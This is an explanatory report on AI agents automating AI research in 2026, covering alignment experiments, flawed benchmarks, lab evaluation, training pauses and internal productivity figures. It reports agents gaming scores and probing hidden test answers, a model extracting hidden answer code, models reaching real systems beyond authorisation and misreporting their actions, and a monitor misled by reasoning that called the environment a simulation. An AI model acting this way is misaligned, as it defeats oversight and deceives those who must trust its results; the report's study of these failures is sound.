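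The agents came up with their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared findings and code. But people chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. Fixed workflows also held the agents back. When they could choose their own steps, they ran tests that used little compute before committing to full training.

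*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a similar set-up on ten known faults of language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes and making claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. Software also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

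Twenty-eight safety researchers also wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. However, the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents scored about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

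The agents also needed trials that were short and used little compute. Each method trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, so 150 methods took about 75 GPU-hours. If each trial took four days, as in the earlier example, five agents each running one trial at a time would need 120 days. Chen and colleagues expect slow trials to be a problem for harder faults, which may appear only when a model works on a task for days.

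### Gaming the score and moving to larger models

Agents can also raise a score without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran programs against tests to see which ones worked, instead of training the student to judge them. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such shortcuts from the data but predicted none of the ones the agents used. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours.

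Chen and colleagues hid more from the agents and had another Claude model inspect each method's code before it ran. Afterwards, they searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cheating that a Claude model recognised.

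Even a genuine result may not carry over to other tasks or models. The best weak-to-strong method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best made coding worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and performance improved by half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78% of the gap in the small models, so the trial does not settle whether the best method would transfer. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method relied on the larger model's own judgements and that their technique for getting those judgements was too simple.

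A later trial on a production model went better. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

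The small difference probably makes the agent look better than it was, because the agent tuned its data to that audit, while Anthropic's full training also has other aims. Still, the agent did useful data work on a production model once people had given it a way to measure success.

### What extra spending buys

Agents have less room to improve code that people have already worked on for a long time. METR (2026) tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. By March 2026, contestants had cut training time to less than 86 seconds. METR estimated from interviews with two of them that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

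METR used this figure to calculate an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent is better value than a person only below that budget. After spending more than $10,000 on six runs, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of only 1.2%, or about one second of training time.

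The agents' returns fell quickly, perhaps because they could find only certain kinds of improvement. METR compares the search to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks quickly at first, but a second agent like it finds few apples left there. People can still reach the higher apples at about the same cost as before. If so, doubling the spending on agents produces much less than double the progress.

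In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost. If they made up 80%, the same search would be only 20% cheaper even if the agents' thinking cost nothing. METR says its set-up was probably wasteful, because the agents had constant access to four groups of GPUs and ran many experiments. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, since the agents' gains had largely levelled off.

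The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human estimate includes only labour and the agents' costs include experiments. METR also did not test teams of people and agents, which might do better than either alone.

### Questions without a score

Many research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for using AI models and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote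 the papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. This impressed the human researchers, who also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong when early results were disappointing. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other tried six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, based on tests too small to show whether they worked. It then concluded that no such detector could work and wrote a paper saying so. Neither returned to looking for a new approach, although both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent.

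An AI reviewer also warned the agents about many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. It saw only the finished paper, and in up to fifteen rounds of review it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. But the reviewer was too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that Kirgis and colleagues rejected outright. They think better-calibrated reviews might have shown the agents that they needed a new approach. It is also uncertain whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad, since it might have rejected good ones too.

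The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. It used better data but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

The study has no human control group. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, so the result does not show that people would have done better than the AI in six days. But more time might not have helped the AI, because the original authors objected mainly to its choice of experiments and data rather than the number of experiments. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

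Older agents also had trouble with the engineering. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take an idea to a finished paper, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude models for coding. Three failed. In one, training was so slow that it reached its limits after 1% of the steps, and the agent switched to a simpler method that no longer tested the original idea. Agents also declared success when experiments had clearly failed, and people usually had to stop the failed runs.

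The fourth attempt produced a paper on why one way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) does not work. Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one. Acceptance is weaker evidence than a verdict from people who have spent months on the question. Three of the paper's four reviewers were AI models, and even ordinary conference reviews vary widely. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials at NeurIPS that suggest about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review.

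The newer agents reported their results more honestly than the agents that Trehan and Chopra describe. They abandoned claims that their experiments did not support, and the main agents caught five false or invented results from the agents working under them. The set-ups differ too much for a clean comparison, but agents seem to have improved faster at engineering and reporting than at choosing what to do after a setback.

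*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 attempts at 100 research tasks in seven fields. It sorts the failures into 45 patterns and traces the reasoning failures to a common weakness in how agents monitor their own thinking. An AI judge did most of the sorting, and human experts checked it on a sample of 50 attempts.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested one part of this judgement using records of its own researchers working with Claude. It picked 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the answer from Claude Mythos Preview as better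 64% of the time in April 2026.

These moments were selected because the researchers had chosen poorly, which made their choices easier to beat. In another 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time at weak moments and 20% at strong ones, it would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if over 68% of all moments were weak. Anthropic does not report how common each kind is. Under these assumptions, a researcher who always followed the model would do worse unless weak moments were that common, but one who could tell which suggestion was better would gain. The judge might also be biased toward answers from models like itself.

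The test covers only single decisions in work that a person had directed up to that point. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agents worked for days with the consequences of their own earlier choices.

### How much of a lab these experiments cover

The table compares the experiments by the work that people and agents did in each. The last column shows each experiment's scale or total spending, depending on which is available.

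| Experiment | Who chose the question? | Who supplied data and scoring? | Who or what judged the result? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | People | People | Software | Small model |
| Next step | People | People, from real sessions | A Claude model | No new experiments |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | People | People | Software | Under 2 hours per training run; about $18,000 in all |
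| Ten faults | People | People, mostly from public benchmarks | Software and AI graders | About 30 minutes on one GPU per method |
| NanoGPT speedrun | People | People | Software, with repeat tests by METR | Under 2 minutes per training run; over $10,000 in all |
| Unpublished questions | People | Agents chose the data; no fixed score | Authors of the original papers | Hundreds of GPU-hours |
| Four attempts at a paper | Agents proposed, people selected | Agents | People and AI reviewers | Limit of about 6 hours on one GPU |

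In the experiments where agents did best, people had already done much of the data and evaluation work. On the unpublished questions, agents had to choose their own data, and the reviewers listed their choice among the main faults. The agents handled some infrastructure work, such as repairing rented GPUs, but none of them ran a large training run, and none of their results went through the review that precedes a release.

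Even when a problem can be scored well, the time people spend preparing the data and the score can limit how much agents speed up the work. Suppose people need three weeks for that preparation and then two weeks to search for a good method. If agents make the search instant, the project takes three weeks instead of five, a speed-up of 1.67. If the same data and score serve ten searches, the total falls from 23 weeks to three, a speed-up of 7.7. A lab therefore gains most from agents on problems where it can reuse the same data and score many times. But Chen and colleagues note that people have to adapt benchmarks as models improve and the old tasks become too easy.

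METR expects that researchers can cheaply check many improvements to post-training and to the efficiency of running models. But with a new method for base training, a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before the effect on its largest models becomes clear. Small trials can help to choose candidates, but a method can work well in a small model and do little in a large one, as the weak-to-strong result on Sonnet 4 shows.

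How much the failures on open-ended questions matter depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It also suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. The weak-to-strong result supports this for one problem with a quick, reliable score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading labs depends on open-ended research. If half of a lab's research time went to problems with quick, reliable scores, making that half instant would at most double the speed of the research stage, unless the results also reduced the need for the other half.

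More agents could even do harm on tasks that nobody can score reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research includes many such tasks, and that agents could make systematic errors in them that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab might then wrongly believe that it had made a model safe.

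## Evaluation: test results, audits and paused releases

Researchers at an AI lab use test results to find out whether a change helped, and managers use them to decide whether to keep training a model, let staff use it or release it. Faster research increases the demand for tests because every new idea needs at least one. Managers make fewer decisions, but each one can pause a training run or a release for weeks.

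### Telling a real gain from noise

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new data filter makes a model better at coding. She gives the old and new models the same n problems and compares the shares they solve. Luck affects both shares, since another set of problems would have given slightly different results. If each model solves a share of about p, she can be 95% confident of a real difference only when the gap exceeds roughly

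1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If two models each solve about 80% of the problems on a 500-problem test, a researcher can reliably detect a difference between them only if it is at least about 5 percentage points. A single change to a model may well bring a smaller gain, and detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 12,300 problems. She needs fewer if she compares the models problem by problem, because the problems that both solve or both fail then cancel out. Running each model on every problem several times also helps.

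The computers and software that run a test can introduce errors. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, found faults in its testing software during its first large runs of a coding benchmark, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS fixed them, then checked its set-up by trying to reproduce scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

Noise does more harm when a lab tests many ideas and few of them are good. The table uses a hypothetical test that passes 80% of good ideas and 2.5% of useless ones. In the second column, AI produces ten times as many ideas but only twice as many good ones.

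| | 100 ideas, 10 good | 1,000 ideas, 20 good |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that pass | 8 | 16 |
| Useless ideas that pass | 2 | 25 |
| Useless share of all passes | 22% | 60% |
| Good ideas that also pass a retest on new problems | 6 | 13 |
| Useless ideas that also pass the retest | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

The retest solves most of the problem and adds little work, since only about 40 of the 1,000 ideas need it. But it requires a supply of test problems that are new, correct and hard enough to distinguish two good models.

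### Flawed and saturated benchmarks

Such problems are scarce even in coding, where software can do the scoring. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of coding ability. It contains 500 real requests for changes to open-source programs. A model is given the request and the code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI chose the 500 from 1,699 candidates, each checked by three engineers.

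In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain barely above the noise for 500 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many of the hidden tests required details that the request did not mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

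If no model could fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Some models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact wording from some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the benchmark in training, not that it was better at coding.

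OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later the same year. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If the other 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

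OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but these audits also cast doubt on its own high scores. Skilled people carried out more than 7,300 separate reviews of problems to create SWE-bench Verified and audit the two benchmarks, and neither benchmark stayed useful for long.

A faulty benchmark problem does little harm when it affects both versions of a model equally, but it misleads researchers when a new training method only makes the model better at guessing what the hidden tests require.

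Even a sound benchmark becomes useless for comparing models once they solve nearly all of it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also suspected that the model had seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed that summer. The model is much less likely to have seen these, but a test with only 20 problems gives very noisy results. If two models each solve about half of them, the difference between their scores must exceed 31 points before it is clearly more than luck.

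### The cost of longer tasks

As models improve, evaluators also need longer tasks. METR's time-horizon estimates depend on such tasks, yet only 5 of the 228 in its suite take a skilled person 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
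| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, so the second interval is extremely wide. Even the narrower interval spans a factor of eight, which is more than a year of progress when horizons double every 131 days.

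METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Adding long tasks would narrow the range, but skilled people have to do each task first to establish how long it takes. If an evaluator wants 30 tasks of 40 hours, each done by three people, that takes 30 × 40 × 3 = 3,600 hours of work. At $150 an hour it costs $540,000, which is very little compared with a lab's spending on compute. Finding the people is harder, because the evaluator needs 90 of them for a week, or ten for nine weeks, and more if some fail to finish.

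If the tasks have to grow as fast as time horizons, this work increases about sevenfold a year. Calendar time eventually becomes a limit too, because hiring more people does not shorten a single attempt. A 1,000-hour task takes one person about six months, and by then the lab may have replaced the model that the evaluator wanted to test.

A researcher comparing two data filters can do without human baselines, because she can give the same tasks to the models trained on each filter's output without knowing how long a person would need. Human baselines matter more for forecasts and for judging whether a model has become dangerously capable. Long tasks still slow her down, because the models also take longer to attempt them. In cyber evaluations that Anthropic investigated in 2026, single attempts lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

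### AI as examiner

Models can write test problems, check them for faults and grade answers that a simple program cannot score. If they do this well, evaluation can speed up along with research. The SWE-bench Pro audit is one of the better checks on the models' reliability because people and AI agents examined the same tasks.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then studied each one inside the software project it came from, where they could run the tests and read failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers judged each task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements matched the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The engineers and agents differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark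 and the agents in 4.1%. Missing lenient tests is especially harmful if a lab also uses the tasks for reinforcement learning.

In this comparison, a researcher corrected the agents' conclusions, and the engineers could look at the AI analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have increased agreement. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The result supports using agents to find faults under supervision, but it does not show how far a lab can trust them alone. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments judged whole papers and was clearly too lenient.

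Human reviewers make mistakes as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cases in which automated monitors correctly flagged a faulty training environment but a human reviewer dismissed the warning, and the environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

AI's advantage is clearest when there is too much material for people to read. After Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. However, an earlier, smaller search that also relied on AI had missed a group of records containing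 one of the four.

The model under test can also mislead an AI monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of the incidents, the ones that read the model's reasoning missed the most serious case because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and the monitors accepted that. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. A lab that uses several kinds of monitor is therefore less likely to miss an incident because of a weakness they all share.

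Graders of any kind do little to catch a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic had no warning of behaviour this serious from its audits before release. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. In its work on ten known faults of language models, Anthropic also noted that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

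### Permission to continue

These gaps matter most when managers use test results to decide what happens to a model. OpenAI says it required GPT-6 Astra to go through an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches customers. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

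The check before internal use matters more for self-improvement than the check before release, because a delay in the first keeps the lab's own researchers from using the new model.

Managers may also face conflicting test results. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible tasks in which they could cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings may be right for the set-ups tested, in which case neither is a good predictor of how Astra would behave in a new one.

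A good result can be hard to interpret too. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned a lot about the evaluation itself. Running more tests of the same kind would not show whether a model had improved or was avoiding detection. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a lab's internal systems, which depends more on the lab's consent than on the number of evaluators.

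### The stops of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI held up parts of their own work several times in 2026.

| Date | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | Freeze lasted about a month |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Pause lasted two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
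| Announced August 31 | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Evaluations and most training had resumed by the announcement |
| September 20 | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed on October 1 |
| September 28 | OpenAI: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI still described the model as held back on November 18 |

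The April freeze is the clearest case of too little review capacity. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide about each one it flagged, and faults began to appear faster than staff could remove them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs. It also rebuilt its review process and the underlying software.

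More reviewers or a more accurate automatic check could probably have shortened or prevented the freeze. They would have helped less with the software problems, several of which Anthropic blamed on accumulated messy code. Anthropic does not attribute the faster production of environments to AI, so the episode cannot show how much strain AI-assisted research adds. But it closely resembles the review queue at the business software company, except that it involved training environments instead of code.

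Finding a fault early can make a pause much shorter. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company returned to an earlier checkpoint, changed the environments and lost only three days of training.

OpenAI chose to pause training in August while it improved its safeguards. Its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The length of the pause then depended partly on engineering work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff went through the halted jobs one by one to see which could safely resume. On August 18, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Extra security engineers, or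 capable AI agents doing the same work, would probably have shortened the wait.

A larger safety team would have helped less with the largest planned run, because OpenAI was also waiting for evidence from smaller training runs that its models behaved well and its safeguards worked. Adding staff does not reduce the computing time those runs need.

The new safeguards also use compute for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. With a fixed supply of processors, a lab that could run 100 AI agents without monitoring could run about 83 with full monitoring.

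Anthropic stopped some of its evaluations because running them had become dangerous. Its models had reached real systems through an outside partner's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. More evaluators would not have helped until engineers had made testing safe. Anthropic built software that blocks suspicious actions in real time and moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to better-isolated systems. By August 31, some high-risk training environments still needed manual review, and others needed a better version of the blocking software. Anthropic chose the initial halt, but a shortage of reviewers and tools prolonged part of it.

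Moving people out of research raised output in the invented lab, and Anthropic's earlier experience suggests that a real lab can make such moves. From April, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but the moves took months and stopped most work on new product features.

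The September pause began after a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Under the August rules, staff had to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. This alert may have had a lower priority. If it did not, staff stopped the run about two hours later than the rules required.

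OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training restarted on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. AI probably shortened the search for weaknesses, but it also found more of them for engineers to repair. Outside checking took longer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, and as of October 22 they had still not verified OpenAI's repairs.

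Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found problems in time for managers to shelve its release. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that the model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, but that OpenAI did not want persistence if it led to unauthorised actions.

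More evaluators might have found the problem sooner, but they could not have repaired the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. It also planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it would not have to repeat the longest part of training. AI could help investigate the cause and write new training data, as Claude did in Chen and colleagues' trial on a production model.

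OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 27% of the third quarter of 2026. If they affected the same line of models, reinforcement learning on it could have gone 1.37 times as fast without them. By comparison, perfect fault handling would make the 47-day run at most 1.11 times as fast. One exceptional quarter is a poor basis for a forecast, and OpenAI may need fewer emergency repairs now that it has better safeguards. But Anthropic expects monitoring to become harder as models advance, and OpenAI expects Astra's successors to need more safety work. Reaching the next level of capability sooner will also bring forward the date by which a lab needs its next set of safeguards.

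## What labs measure and what their staff report

How much sooner a lab reaches a given milestone depends on its lab speed-up, and only the labs have the records to measure that. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing some of these records in 2026. Most of the figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent work, and converting them into a speed-up requires assumptions about the rest of a lab's work. The companies also chose what to publish, and outsiders have checked little of it.

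### Code, agents and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative estimate, because its tracking has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

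Engineers also merged more code. Lines merged per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts the increase over that level at 2.5-fold in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8-fold in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter, it was eightfold.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

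OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. This spending is consistent with the 100-fold rise, mentioned earlier, in the share of research compute that OpenAI uses to run coding models.

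Running time is a poor measure of what agents achieve, because an agent can spend an hour on a hopeless approach and three agents can duplicate each other's work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science.

The number of experiments is closer to research output. In August, OpenAI's experimenters ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power also grew significantly, and people with more processors can run more experiments without help from AI. A rise in experiments per GPU-hour would be better evidence that AI helped, although it could also mean that researchers had switched to smaller runs.

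People still have to steer the agents. At OpenAI, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, though another Claude model judged success.

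Agents need steering, which limits how many one person can use. If a task keeps an agent busy for two hours and needs 20 minutes of a person's attention, that person can keep at most six agents working, even if the lab could afford sixty.

### Which work AI leads

OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, agents produced more in every phase. Technical help and monitoring of runs grew notably, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. An important plan can take only a few lines, so this measure may understate AI's part in planning. However, OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

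Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three sets of figures, one of which rates how far AI had taken over each kind of work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which also comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI alone). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so these figures would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own work.

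The index does not translate directly into speed. If the percentages were shares of staff time, and the 26% that Claude leads took no time while everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from the work on which people and AI collaborate, and that label could cover both a task that AI makes 1.2 times as fast and one that it makes five times as fast.

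### Old and new bottlenecks

Anthropic calls its bottleneck in human code review a sign of Amdahl's law. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours of a 40-hour week reading colleagues' code. With the eightfold increase in code, reading it all at the old pace would take 32 hours.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on its chat website and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. The checks in use at the time had missed these bugs, so the reviewer would have been a useful addition, though not enough on its own. The estimate leaves out false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

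Anthropic also needs software to oversee the agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any time. According to Raj, a monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and about 50 of these reach a person. At half an hour each, reading those 50 would take 25 hours a week, and reading all 100,000 would take 1,250 people working full time. Anthropic has kept human review from limiting the agents by relying on software to choose which transcripts people read.

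Staff working with Claude have also come up with ideas for far more projects, tools and simulations than Anthropic can pursue. The company does not say whether it lacks people, processors or something else.

At OpenAI, agents seem to have sped up debugging, a bottleneck in the infrastructure stage. Researchers used to ask other teams for help when an experiment would not run properly. In 2026, attendance fell at the help sessions that several teams held, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that the questions moved to. This is better evidence than most of the labs' figures because it does not depend on people's guesses about their own productivity.

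Other OpenAI figures suggest that GPUs are scarce. On August 7, the company restricted where staff could run Astra. Over the next week, the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of these GPUs and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, though these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

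### From lines of code to researcher uplift

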